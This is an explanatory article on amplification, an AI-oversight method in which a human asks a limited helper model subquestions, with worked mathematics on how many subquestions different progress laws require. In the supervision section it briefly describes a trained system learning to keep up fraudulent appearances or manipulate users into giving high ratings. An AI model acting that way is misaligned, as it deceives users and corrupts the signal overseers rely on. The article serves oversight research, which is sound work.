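# Answering Hard Questions by Asking a Limited Helper: How Amplification Works and How Many Subquestions It Needs

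## How a human answers a hard question by asking a bounded helper

Amplification is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) on questions that a person can't answer, or judge answers to, alone. The person breaks the hard question into smaller ones, asks them of an AI model that can handle small questions but not the hard one, and works out an answer from the replies. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, proposed it because the usual ways of training a model need someone who can recognise a good answer.

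The *overseer* is the person whose judgement the method extends. The *helper* is the model that answers the smaller questions, or *subquestions*, and its replies are *subanswers*. The overseer and as many copies of the helper as the work requires make up the *amplified system*. Many of the original papers use H for the human and X or A for the model, but here H always stands for the helper.

### The supervision problem

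A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can supply it, since a program can tell who won. No simple program can tell whether a car is driving well, but a person can. The paper also describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task, or take in enough of the relevant information to tell whether a model has done it well. Waiting for the outcome is little help either, since for a task like designing a transit system, each new data point takes about ten years to arrive.

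Developers of language models still rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This is usually easier for people than showing the model what to do, because judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, but the raters must still be able to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two cases where this fails. In one, a rater has to decide how good a move by the Go program AlphaGo is, and in the other, a lawyer has to check an AI-written contract of several thousand pages. The lawyer could check the contract given enough time, but even one rating would take so long that it would cost too much. The Go rater may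 be unable to judge the move at all.

People already misjudge much of what they have to check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans, false claims and deceptive behaviour. Committees of three unassisted raters reached the right verdict on 62.5% of the items. This figure is a poor guide to oversight in general, because the study deliberately used tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, but those are the tasks that need oversight.

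Raters who cannot judge an output still rate it, and training continues with a worse signal. Christiano and colleagues describe a system whose developers use reported user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. The two correlate well enough until training optimizes hard for satisfaction alone. Then the system may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once somebody makes it the target.

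Supervision can also fail because there is too much work to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code. They expect AI to produce more than human reviewers can check long before its work becomes too difficult for experts to judge. Amplification addresses difficulty but does not directly help with volume. In its plain form it makes the volume problem worse, because an overseer who asks a string of subquestions spends more time on each case than a rater who gives a quick verdict. Its proponents hope to recover the time through distillation, which trains the helper to give the amplified system's answers directly.

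### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described amplification in blog posts in 2016, and the forum LessWrong republished one of them, *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), in January 2019. The post starts from the difficulty of saying what a powerful AI system should aim at. A precise statement of people's real goals would be enormously complicated, and many of the consequences they care about lie years or decades away. Christiano therefore set out to define a procedure that turns any given system into a somewhat better one, rather than to define a good system. The problem looked less tractable to him than the others on his list, and he thought it a poor choice for machine-learning researchers, though perhaps a good one for people with a philosophical bent.

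Ought, a non-profit research organisation with Christiano on its board, studied the same idea in human reasoning. Its researchers asked whether people can do difficult thinking in small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole, and called this question *factored cognition*. In a May 2018 presentation, they described software for testing this, in which the helpers were other people. Later that year, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built the procedure into a training method, iterated amplification, and ran it on five toy problems with a hand-written algorithm in place of the overseer.

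AI laboratories now class the method as a form of *amplified oversight*, which covers any technique that uses AI to extend human judgement. (Many authors say *scalable oversight* for much the same thing.) Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety in April 2025, aim for feedback on each output as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind it and could reflect on it without limit. To guard against AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, they plan first to train the model to pursue the intended goals, and then to contain the damage if that fails. Amplified oversight is the first step in the training because the other training measures need a sound signal.

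Iterated amplification gets only a short entry in that plan. Most of the effort was meant to go into a rival method, *debate*, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. The reasons for preferring debate were its theoretical properties and the fact that current language models already allow experiments on it. In both methods, AI systems take over subquestions on a person's behalf, but in a debate the answer comes from a party with a position to defend, whereas in amplification each subquestion goes to a separate copy of the helper whose only job is to answer it.

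In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The experiments of Shi and colleagues from the same month are not encouraging either. In one form of help they tested, the model divides the task, fills in the pieces on which it has high confidence and leaves the rest to the person, which looks like amplification with the roles reversed. Committees with this help were right on 64.5% of items, two points more than without it. But on the items that the same model family got wrong by itself, which are the ones a human check is meant to catch, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the help. Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the drop. On one of their datasets the model pre-filled 96% of the pieces, so raters mostly reviewed its work. An overseer in Christiano's sense decides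 what to ask, and the experiment does not show whether that works better.

### The question loop

Christiano and colleagues lay down the following procedure.

1. The overseer receives the hard question, Q.
2. The overseer thinks of a subquestion, Q₁, whose answer would help with Q, and sends it to the helper.
3. The helper returns a subanswer, A₁.
4. Having read A₁, the overseer chooses Q₂, and so on until there are k subanswers. The designers fix the number k beforehand.
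5. The overseer writes the final answer, A.

The transcript, or complete record, is the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Q_k, A_k, A). The helper provides the subanswers, Aᵢ = H(Qᵢ), and the overseer provides everything else. The helper receives Qᵢ, and sometimes access to a document that the question is about, but not Q or the earlier exchanges, so Qᵢ must include anything the helper needs from them.

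Christiano's 2016 post gives the standard small example. The hard question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The overseer first asks the helper this directly, and the helper replies that it does not know. The overseer then asks three subquestions, so k is 3. The first is how to quantify solubility, and the helper answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The other two are how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre of water, and the helper answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The overseer concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt, though the ratio of the two figures is closer to 5.6.

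The helper supplied a definition and two quantities. The overseer saw that a definition was needed, used it to request two numbers, and did the division. The overseer never asked the helper for a comparison, which was the one thing it could not do. Any current chatbot would answer the original question immediately, but the example only needs a helper that cannot. The same kind of exchange applies to stronger helpers and harder questions.

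In paulfchristiano's definition, the amplified system's answer is whatever the overseer has come up with when time runs out. Amplification has worked if this answer is better than the helper's own, or if the system can handle harder questions than the helper can. It still counts if the system uses vastly more computation than the helper alone, which he expects it will. The definition compares the system only with the helper, but a supervisor also has to care how it compares with the overseer working unaided. If the helper's replies are useless, the amplified system is in effect just the overseer, as Christiano and colleagues note of early training, when the model still answers at random.

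The salt and sugar example leaves out one part of the overseer's job, because nobody disputes what "more soluble" means. Christiano and colleagues describe comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where people would disagree about what "better" means. The overseer might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong with either. They must then decide how much convenience is worth how much money, which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years. No external measure settles these value judgements, so the standard for a good answer lies in how the overseer picks subquestions and combines the replies. This is why Christiano and colleagues keep a person in the loop. If an independent measure of quality existed, a program could instead search for whatever scored best on it.

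The overseer can also delegate parts of the job to the helper. Given the subanswers, another copy of the helper can draft the final answer, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to do better than a copy that has not seen them. Once the helper becomes very capable, it could also propose the subquestions.

### What bounds the helper

The helper is assumed to have limits. The most important is its *ability bound*, the highest level of difficulty at which it answers questions reliably on its own. The overseer's skill lies in finding subquestions below the bound whose answers bear on a question above it. Using a single bound assumes that questions can be ranked on one scale of difficulty, which is a simplification. The helper in the example can answer "how many grams dissolve in a litre?" but not "which dissolves better?", even though the second question does not look harder to a person. An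 overseer who misjudges where the bound lies will get an "I don't know" or, worse, a confident mistake.

The overseer and the helper also have limited time. The overseer has twenty seconds in the salt and sugar example, and Christiano mentions eight hours as a realistic figure. For the general problem, he supposes that the overseer has a day and the helper takes one second per run. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an overseer who waits for each subanswer before asking the next question can receive at most 86,400 subanswers, and far fewer after allowing for time to read and think.

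Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a web page that introduces the project, makes the same point with people in place of models. In fifteen minutes at a computer, you probably can't answer a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry, a topic in theoretical physics, if you have never studied the field. But suppose that during those fifteen minutes you could delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself, who have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that you see their replies immediately. Ought calls this one-step amplification. The hundred copies work for twenty-five hours in total, but if you use them all, you have on average nine seconds to write each task and read its result, so your attention is scarcer than their labour.

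A third limit is the amount of text that anyone sees. Christiano and colleagues consider a question about a hundred-page design document, such as what the largest risks of carrying it out are. The answer depends on the whole document, but the overseer may be able to split up the question without reading all of it, by looking at small parts as needed and asking about pieces that depend on ever smaller stretches of text, down to isolated facts. In practice, Ought found that if a subquestion has to be short plain text, nobody can ask why the protagonist of a certain novel crashed the car, because the novel does not fit into the question. Its software therefore lets messages contain pointers, which are references to longer texts that the recipient can open where necessary.

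Some of these limits are deliberate. In Ought's software, each subquestion goes to a different person, who has a short time, for example fifteen minutes, and sees only the question and the replies to any further subquestions they ask. Nobody can build up an understanding over many steps without writing it down, so the written record contains whatever passed from one step to the next, which is a large part of the appeal for a supervisor. The limits also force people to think in a way they normally do not. Ought's researchers were open about this and said they wanted to record a way of reasoning that people would endorse, even if it differed from how people reason day to day.

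### Asking in sequence and asking in parallel

In the loop above, each subquestion can depend on the original question and all earlier subquestions and answers, so Qᵢ = O(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₁), where O is the overseer's choice of the next subquestion. The overseer can instead write all k subquestions at the start, having seen only Q, and send them to k copies of the helper at once. With the one-second helper, the overseer waits one second for the answers in this parallel version, compared with k seconds in the sequential version.

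An overseer who asks subquestions in parallel cannot use one answer to decide what to ask next. The salt and sugar exchange is partly sequential, because until the overseer knows how solubility is measured, it is not clear which numbers to ask for. The requests for the two numbers are independent and could go out together. Two of the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used are clearer examples, one sequential and one parallel. For the first, suppose that one fixed shuffle rearranges 64 cards, and the question is where a given card ends up after ten such shuffles. The overseer can ask where it is after five. If the answer is position 12, the next subquestion is where a card in position 12 goes after five more shuffles, which the overseer could not have written without the first answer. The second problem is to add up a function's values over all strings of zeros and ones that match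 a pattern with some places left blank. The overseer fills the first blank once with 0 and once with 1, asks for the two sums in either order or at the same time, and adds them.

Christiano and colleagues see tasks like the shuffled-card one as an advantage of their scheme over human teamwork. A firm cannot easily put fifty people on a job in which each step depends on the one before, but a new copy of the helper can start as soon as the last one finishes. They are right that such tasks remain possible, but the overseer has to wait while the steps run one after another.

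Ought's *One-step amplification*, a chapter in a September 2022 programming tutorial, shows the parallel form with a language model in both roles. A program prompts the model for subquestions about how creatine, a food supplement, affects cognition. These include what creatine is, what cognition is and what side effects creatine has on cognition. The program collects all the subanswers at once and puts them in front of the original question as background. Without the background, the model's answer is that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With it, the answer is that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding gains in memory and reaction time and others finding no significant effect. The second answer is more careful and seems more useful, but the tutorial includes this single pair of outputs as an illustration and doesn't check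 either against the medical literature. The example also shows a drawback of choosing all the subquestions before seeing any answers. A definition of cognition adds little here, and an overseer reading the replies one at a time might have asked about trials in healthy adults instead.

### The gap and the progress rate

To reason about how many subquestions an overseer needs, we define two further quantities, both idealised. The *gap* is a number that measures how far the overseer is from being able to answer the hard question. It starts large and shrinks as useful subanswers come in, and when it is small enough the overseer can write the answer. The *progress rate* is how much one subanswer is assumed to reduce the gap.

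Nobody can measure the gap from a transcript, and the salt and sugar example shows that it can shrink unevenly. The reply about how to measure solubility narrows the problem a good deal. The figure of 360 grams for salt doesn't help the overseer tell which substance is more soluble until the figure for sugar arrives, and then the gap closes. A steady progress rate is at best an average over such steps. The rate also depends on the overseer, since a clumsy subquestion leaves the gap unchanged however good the helper is.

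Christiano and colleagues require very little of the progress rate, only that subanswers help "at all". If ten copies of the helper working together do 10% better than one copy, the amplified system still produces answers worth learning from. That is enough for a method that trains the helper repeatedly on slightly better answers, but not for an overseer with one hard question and one day. If each subanswer closes only a small part of the gap, the overseer can need more subquestions than fit in a working day. The number depends heavily on whether each subanswer closes a fixed amount of the gap or a fixed share of what remains.

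## How the progress made per subquestion sets the number of subquestions

In the simplest case, one overseer asks subquestions one after another. This case assumes that every subquestion lies below the helper's ability bound, so the overseer never has to split one further, and that every subanswer is correct. Both assumptions are optimistic, and relaxing either one increases the number of subquestions needed.

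R₀ is the gap before the first subquestion, and R is the gap at any later point. The overseer can write an acceptable answer before the gap reaches zero, and the tolerance e is the largest gap at which this is possible. N is the number of subquestions needed to bring the gap from R₀ down to e. Finding N requires a progress law, a rule for how much the nth subanswer reduces the gap.

### Five progress laws

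Suppose each subanswer removes the same amount, c. After n subanswers the gap is R₀ − cn, and setting this equal to e gives

N = (R₀ − e)/c,

rounded up to a whole number. Twice the gap takes about twice as many subquestions. Work that amounts to going through a list behaves like this. In the shuffled-card problem, a helper that can follow a card through only one shuffle needs ten subquestions for ten shuffles, and each one brings the overseer one shuffle closer. A helper that can follow a card through five shuffles needs two. So c depends partly on how much the helper can do at once.

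Now suppose each subanswer removes a fixed fraction p of whatever gap remains. The gap is R₀(1 − p) after one subanswer, R₀(1 − p)² after two and R₀(1 − p)ⁿ after n. Setting the last expression equal to e and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

N = ln(R₀/e)/(−ln(1 − p)).

The minus sign makes the denominator positive, because 1 − p is less than 1 and its logarithm is negative. The count depends on R₀ and e only through their ratio. If p is 10%, doubling the starting gap adds about seven subquestions, whatever its size. The gap never reaches zero under this law, so the count also depends on the tolerance. At the same p, making e ten times smaller takes about 22 more subquestions.

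Progress may also slow down because the overseer asks the most useful subquestions first. Suppose the nth subanswer removes c/n, so that the first removes c, the second c/2 and the third c/3. After N subanswers the total is c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N). The sum in brackets grows without limit, but very slowly, and for large N it is close to ln N + 0.577. The overseer is therefore done when c(ln N + 0.577) equals R₀ − e, which gives

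N ≈ exp((R₀ − e)/c − 0.577),

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. The count grows exponentially in R₀/c, and every extra c of gap multiplies it by 2.7. Put another way, each doubling of the number of subquestions buys the same further progress, about 0.7c, whether the overseer goes from ten to twenty or from one million to two.

Gains can shrink faster than that. If the first subanswer removes g, and each later one removes q times as much as the one before, with q less than 1, the total after n subanswers is g(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q). However long the overseer carries on, this total stays below g/(1 − q). If that limit is larger than R₀ − e, then

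N = ln(1 − (1 − q)(R₀ − e)/g)/ln q.

If the gains can't add up to the whole gap, the gap never closes. A small difference in the first gain can decide whether this happens. Suppose the gap is 99 and each gain is 5% smaller than the last. An overseer whose first gain is 5 finishes after 90 subquestions, but one whose first gain is 4.9 never finishes, because its gains can't total more than 98.

The fixed-fraction law is a special case of this one. An overseer who removes 10% of the remaining gap each time, starting from a gap of 100, gains 10, then 9, then 8.1. Each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, and together they add up to 100. Another overseer could make the same gains on a gap of 200 and would never get more than halfway. The overseers couldn't tell which case they were in without knowing the size of the gap, which nobody can measure.

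Finally, each subanswer might make the next one more useful. If the first removes g and each later one removes (1 + r) times as much as the one before, the total after n subanswers is g((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)/r, and

N = ln(1 + r(R₀ − e)/g)/ln(1 + r).

The number of subquestions is again roughly logarithmic in the gap, but this time because the gains grow. Each gain equals g plus r times the total progress so far, so the more the overseer has learned, the more the next subquestion helps.

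### When the remaining gap sets the pace

The fixed-amount and fixed-fraction laws are two cases of one equation. Treat n as a continuous quantity, and let the gap fall at a rate that depends on a power of the gap itself:

dR/dn = −cRᵃ.

With a = 0 the gap falls by a constant amount c per subquestion. With a = 1 it falls in proportion to what remains, which is the fixed-fraction law with c = −ln(1 − p). A fraction of 10% per subquestion corresponds to a c of about 0.105. Separating the variables and integrating from e to R₀ gives N = ln(R₀/e)/c when a is 1, and for any other a

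N = (R₀^(1−a) − e^(1−a))/(c(1 − a)).

The exponent a describes how much progress per subquestion slows as the overseer gets close to an answer. If a is less than 1, the gap closes completely after a finite number of subquestions. If a is 1 or more, the gap never reaches zero, and the number of subquestions needed depends on how large a remaining gap is acceptable.

Suppose the gap starts at 100, the tolerance e is 1, and c is set for each exponent a so that progress starts at 2 per subquestion. Then exponents of 0, ½, 1 and 2 give counts of about 50, 90, 230 and 4,950. Doubling the starting gap to 200 without changing c gives about 100, 131, 265 and 4,975. Keeping the gap at 100 but halving the tolerance to ½ gives about 50, 93, 265 and 9,950. The count therefore depends almost entirely on how far away the overseer starts when a is 0, and on how precise the answer has to be when a is 2.

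The other three laws do not fit the equation because their gains depend on how many subquestions the overseer has already asked. A larger starting gap does not make their first step bigger. Choosing between the two types requires knowing whether progress slows because the last part of the problem is hard to pin down or because the overseer is running out of good subquestions.

### A worked example

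The table uses made-up numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. The tolerance e is 1 throughout. "Rate doubled" means that the gap is 100 and the first figure in the left-hand column is twice as large, for example 4 per subquestion instead of 2, or 20% instead of 10%.

| What each subanswer removes | Subquestions, R₀ = 100 | Subquestions, R₀ = 200 | R₀ = 100, rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 every time | 50 | 100 | 25 |
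| 10% of the remaining gap | 44 | 51 | 21 |
| 10/n on the nth subquestion | about 11,200 | about 246 million | 79 |
| 2 at first, then 5% less each time | never | never | never |
| 2 at first, then 10% more each time | 19 | 26 | 14 |

The number of subquestions depends more on the assumed law of progress than on the starting rate. Three of the five overseers start by removing 2 from a gap of 100. One finishes after 50 subquestions, another after 19, and the third never finishes. The other two start by removing 10, and one finishes after 44 subquestions while the other takes about 11,200.

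When the gap doubles, the 10% overseer needs seven more subquestions, partly because its first step, 10% of the gap, is also larger. The 10/n overseer needs 22,000 times as many, 246 million instead of 11,200. Suppose, as in Christiano's general problem, that the helper takes one second per run and the overseer has a day. Then 11,200 subquestions take about three hours of waiting, which is feasible if the overseer reads very little, but 246 million take almost eight years.

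The effect of the starting rate also depends on the law. Doubling the rate halves the number of subquestions for an overseer who makes steady progress, and saves five subquestions for one whose gains compound. Under the 10/n law, it cuts the number from about 11,200 to 79, because doubling c halves the exponent. If that law held, finding a better helper or writing better subquestions would be the best use of effort, and asking more subquestions would be close to useless.

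It is hard to tell from early progress which law holds. After 50 subquestions, the 10/n overseer has removed 45 of the 99 units, and the overseer whose gains shrink by 5% with each subquestion has removed 37. Both have slowed down a lot, and neither is halfway. The first would eventually remove all 99 units, but the second will never get past 40.

### The fewest subquestions that could be enough

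So far, c could be so large that a single subanswer closes the gap. But if the replies are short, information theory sets a minimum number of subquestions. Suppose the hard question has M possible answers, and the helper only replies yes or no. N subanswers allow 2ᴺ possible sequences of replies. The overseer's final answer depends on the sequence, so if any of the M answers might be right, there must be at least M sequences, and N must be at least log₂ M. For a million candidates, 19 subquestions are too few, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288, and 20 are enough, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If each reply is a digit from 0 to 9, six are enough.

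With longer replies, the minimum number of subquestions is not very informative, because one reply could state the answer. But a helper that could do that would not need an overseer to break the question down.

To find one candidate in a million with 20 yes/no questions, the overseer needs each question to split the remaining candidates in half. "Is the right answer in the first half of this list?" does this, but it is usually about as hard as the original question. The subquestions the helper can answer will often split the candidates unevenly. A question whose answer is "no" nine times out of ten provides 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an evenly balanced question. Finding one candidate in a million takes more than 42 such questions on average, even when every answer is correct.

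This example also shows that a claim of steady progress per subanswer doesn't give a count of subquestions until we choose a scale for measuring the gap. If the gap is the number of remaining candidates, each question halves it, which is the fixed-fraction law with p = ½. If the gap is the number of missing bits, it starts at about 20 and falls by one with each question, which is the fixed-amount law. The overseer asks the same questions in both cases. The effect of doubling the gap also depends on the scale. Twice as many candidates take one more question, while twice as many missing bits means about a trillion candidates and 40 questions.

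Debate has a similar minimum. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debate transcript the judge has to read. If the judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, the verdict can depend on at most 2^ℓ bits. So if the right answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits.

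More surprisingly, a number of that order is also enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. In a computation with 2²⁰ elementary steps, about a million, one debater writes down the result of every step and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step it is, and three more to check it. The judge can read so few bits because the debaters write out the results and find the error. In amplification, the helper only answers what the overseer asks, so the overseer has to find the step to check without anyone pointing to it.

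### What could produce each law

Best-of-k sampling, the simplest way to use many copies of a helper, puts the same question to all of them and keeps the best answer. Suppose the quality of an answer varies at random and follows an exponential distribution with mean c, so good answers become rarer by a constant factor with each step up in quality. The nth answer has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and when it is, it beats the previous best by c on average. The nth answer therefore adds c/n on average, which is exactly the c/n law.

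Other distributions give similar or worse results, as long as very good answers are rare enough. Let M(t) be the average of exp(tX), where X is the quality of one answer, and suppose it is finite for some positive t. The exponential function curves upwards, so exp(t × the average best of n) is at most the average of exp(t × the best of n). That is at most n × M(t), because the largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms shows that the average best of n answers is at most (ln n + ln M(t))/t, so it grows no faster than ln n. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, it grows more slowly, at most as σ√(2 ln n). Sampling does much better if exceptional answers are fairly common. If the chance of exceeding a quality x falls only as 1/x², four times as many samples give a best answer about twice as good.

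All of this assumes that the overseer can tell which answer is best, which they often can't do for a question they can't answer or judge. Sampling also can't produce an answer that the helper could never give. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove a version of this for AI coding agents. Picking the best of several agents' results reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner than that agent would alone, but can't exceed it. This is a good reason to ask different subquestions instead of repeating one.

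Looking ahead through a tree of options also has logarithmic returns. If each decision has three options, examining every plan one step deeper takes three times as many subquestions. If each extra step adds about the same value, progress grows with the logarithm of the number of subquestions.

*Insights that combine.* Returns may also increase because subanswers can be combined. Among n subanswers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each new subanswer combines usefully with each earlier one, the gain from the nth subquestion grows in proportion to n. With gains of 2, 4, 6 and so on, the overseer closes a gap of 100 with 10 subquestions and a gap of 200 with 14. For gaps of this size, that is fewer subquestions than with gains that compound at 10%. For a gap of 10,000, however, the overseer needs 100 subquestions with these gains and 66 with compounding.

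Gains compound only if each subanswer makes the next one more valuable in proportion to everything learned so far. The overseer's first subquestion about salt and sugar did something like this, but only once, and it's hard to think of questions where this would keep happening.

Compounding also depends on the overseer recognising, without a search, which subanswers fit together. Twenty subanswers have about a million possible subsets. If the overseer has to ask the helper about each subset, that takes about a million further subquestions, and progress again grows only logarithmically with the number of subquestions.

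Boosting is a well-known case in machine learning where a small gain per round provably adds up to a large one. It builds an accurate classifier out of poor ones, using training examples whose correct yes/no labels are known. In each round, the algorithm picks a weak learner, a rule that does a little better than a coin toss, and then gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong, so that the next rule has to beat chance on those in particular. At the end all the rules vote, and the more accurate ones count for more. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published AdaBoost, the standard version, in 1997.

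Suppose the rule's weighted error ε is at most ½ − γ in every round, where γ is its edge over chance. Each round multiplies an upper bound on the final error by 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is at most √(1 − 4γ²) and therefore at most exp(−2γ²). So after T rounds, the vote gets at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples wrong. This is the fixed-fraction law with p = 1 − exp(−2γ²).

A rule that is right 60% of the time has an edge γ of 0.1, so p is about 2%, and the bound falls from 1 to 0.01 after 231 rounds. An edge of 0.05 takes 922 rounds, because the count is roughly proportional to 1/γ². Any positive edge eventually brings the bound down to 0.01, as long as the rules keep that edge in every round.

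The boosting guarantee does not cover an overseer who gets slightly useful replies, or a helper that revises its own work. In a refinement loop, a model drafts an answer, a person or program criticises it, and the model revises it. Each round works on the remaining error, as in boosting, but boosting needs known labels to find the examples that earlier rules got wrong. An overseer with one hard question has no such labels, though a loop that writes code can at least run tests to find some errors.

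Even so, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that coding loops do not meet the conditions. A boosting algorithm keeps every rule and combines their votes, but in a refinement loop each draft overwrites the last. The loop also keeps no weights to direct later rounds towards the cases that still fail. Somebody could change these design choices, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not built a system that does so and know of nobody who has.

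The edge is harder to arrange because it has to hold in every round on whatever the earlier rounds got wrong, and revisions by one model tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 workers from one model family on 55 coding tasks. On 23 tasks, at least half of the workers failed, so a simple majority vote could not get those tasks right, and on at least one task all 30 failed. The workers differed only in model size, prompt and random variation, so a more varied group might do better.

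When the same workers take part in every round, and no weighted vote of the group can get its error below some share ε₀, their edge γ can't last indefinitely. Boosting's bound on the error keeps falling while the edge lasts, but it can't fall below the smallest error the group can achieve. The edge therefore lasts at most ln(1/ε₀)/(2γ²) rounds. If ε₀ is 5% and γ is 0.1, that is 149 rounds. A larger budget does not change this limit. An overseer who repeatedly asks one helper for revisions faces the same kind of limit.

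A weaker result still holds without relying on boosting. If a quality score starts at V₀ and can't exceed 1, the gains add up to at most 1 − V₀, so either the loop stops or its gains shrink towards zero. If every gain were at least c, there could be no more than (1 − V₀)/c rounds, which is the fixed-amount count again. For example, a draft that starts at 0.6 and gains 0.05 per round can improve for at most eight rounds. Shrinking gains may add up to the whole distance, as under the fixed-fraction law, or to much less, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether the score gets close to 1.

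### What the published accounts assume

Most descriptions of amplification, including that of Christiano and colleagues, leave the progress law implicit. In their toy problems, answering one question took between three and ten calls to the helper. But a known algorithm chose the subquestions, and the helper had already been trained on slightly easier versions of the same problem, so we can infer little from those figures about questions that nobody knows how to divide.

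The example of ten copies that do 10% better than one is consistent with very different ways that performance could grow with the number of copies. If every copy adds one percentage point, a hundred copies do 100% better. If every tenfold increase adds ten points, a hundred copies do 20% better, and it takes ten billion to do 100% better.

paulfchristiano sets no size for the gain either, but he does have a term for the case in which progress runs out. An *obstruction* is, roughly, a measure of how capable a system is, together with a threshold on it that no amount of amplification can cross. In the worked example, the overseer whose gains shrink by 5% meets one at 40.

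Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* comes closer to giving a count. It describes a procedure f(x, n), where x is the task and n is the number of calls to a human helper. A procedure is scalable if its answers get better as resources increase. By this definition, the procedure is scalable under every law in the table, including the one that never closes the gap. But Ought also wants to "convert money into predictable progress on cognitive tasks", which requires knowing which law applies. Ought then asks whether, for any task and any other method of solving it, some n is large enough for f to do at least as well. It admits that this isn't yet a precise question, because people can't reliably judge which of two solutions to a complex task is better. Even if the answer were clearly yes, it wouldn't tell us how large n must be, since 44 and 246 million would both count as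 large enough.

Other authors state their assumptions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define a valid decomposition as one in which correct subanswers determine the answer to the original question, and they use this definition to derive how many runs a debate needs. For amplification, the clearest statement is in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019). The paper sorts tasks into levels of difficulty, T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., and assumes that a person can split any task at one level into finitely many slightly easier tasks at the level below. It calls this a strong assumption.

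If we measure progress in levels, this is the fixed-amount law, with each split making one level of progress. There can be more subquestions than levels, because a split replaces one task with several, and each of those may need splitting in turn. Evans and colleagues warn that without further training, the number of calls to the model can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

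## What it costs when the subquestions must be split again

Some subquestions will lie above the helper's ability bound. Somebody then has to keep splitting those until every piece is easy enough for the helper. The result is a *decomposition tree*, with the hard question at the top, its subquestions below it, and at the bottom the *leaves*, which the helper answers directly. We still assume that every subanswer is correct.

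Let D be the difficulty of the hard question and h the ability bound, measured on the same scale. Suppose that every question harder than h splits into b subquestions, each of some lower difficulty D′. The number of questions in the tree, counting the hard one, is then

T(D) = bT(D′) + 1,

with T(D) = 1 when D is h or less. This is a recurrence, a formula with T on both sides, and we can solve it by counting levels. If it takes d levels of splitting to get from D down to h, the tree has bᵈ leaves. It has 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ questions in all, which adds up to (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1) when b is more than 1. The number of levels depends on how much easier a subquestion is than the question it came from.

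### Halving the difficulty or lowering it by a step

Suppose each subquestion is a fixed fraction 1/c as hard as the question above it. After d levels the difficulty is D/cᵈ, which equals h when cᵈ = D/h. Since b is c raised to the power log b/log c, the number of leaves is

bᵈ = (D/h)^(log b/log c).

If D = 64, h = 4 and each split halves the difficulty, the difficulty falls from 64 to 32, 16, 8 and then 4, which takes four levels of splitting. With two subquestions per split the tree has 16 leaves, and with three it has 81. If the hard question were twice as hard, there would be one more level, and the number of leaves would double or triple.

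Now suppose each split lowers the difficulty by a fixed amount s. Getting from D to h takes (D − h)/s levels, so the tree has b^((D−h)/s) leaves, which grows exponentially with D. If s = 4, the same question takes 15 levels, and with only two subquestions per split the tree has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves.

| Each subquestion is | Subquestions per split | Levels, D = 64 | Leaves, D = 64 | All questions, D = 64 | Leaves, D = 128 |
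|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half as hard | 2 | 4 | 16 | 31 | 32 |
| half as hard | 3 | 4 | 81 | 121 | 243 |
| 4 easier | 2 | 15 | 32,768 | 65,535 | about 2.1 billion |
| 4 easier | 3 | 15 | about 14.3 million | about 21.5 million | about 618 trillion |

A better helper makes the tree smaller, but how much smaller depends on the law. Doubling the bound from 4 to 8 removes one level under either law, so with two subquestions per split it halves the number of leaves. Under the halving law, each further doubling does the same. Under the step law, doubling the bound from 8 to 16 removes two levels, and doubling it from 16 to 32 removes four. Under this law, the helper would need a bound of 48 to get down to 16 leaves, and it could then nearly answer the hard question by itself.

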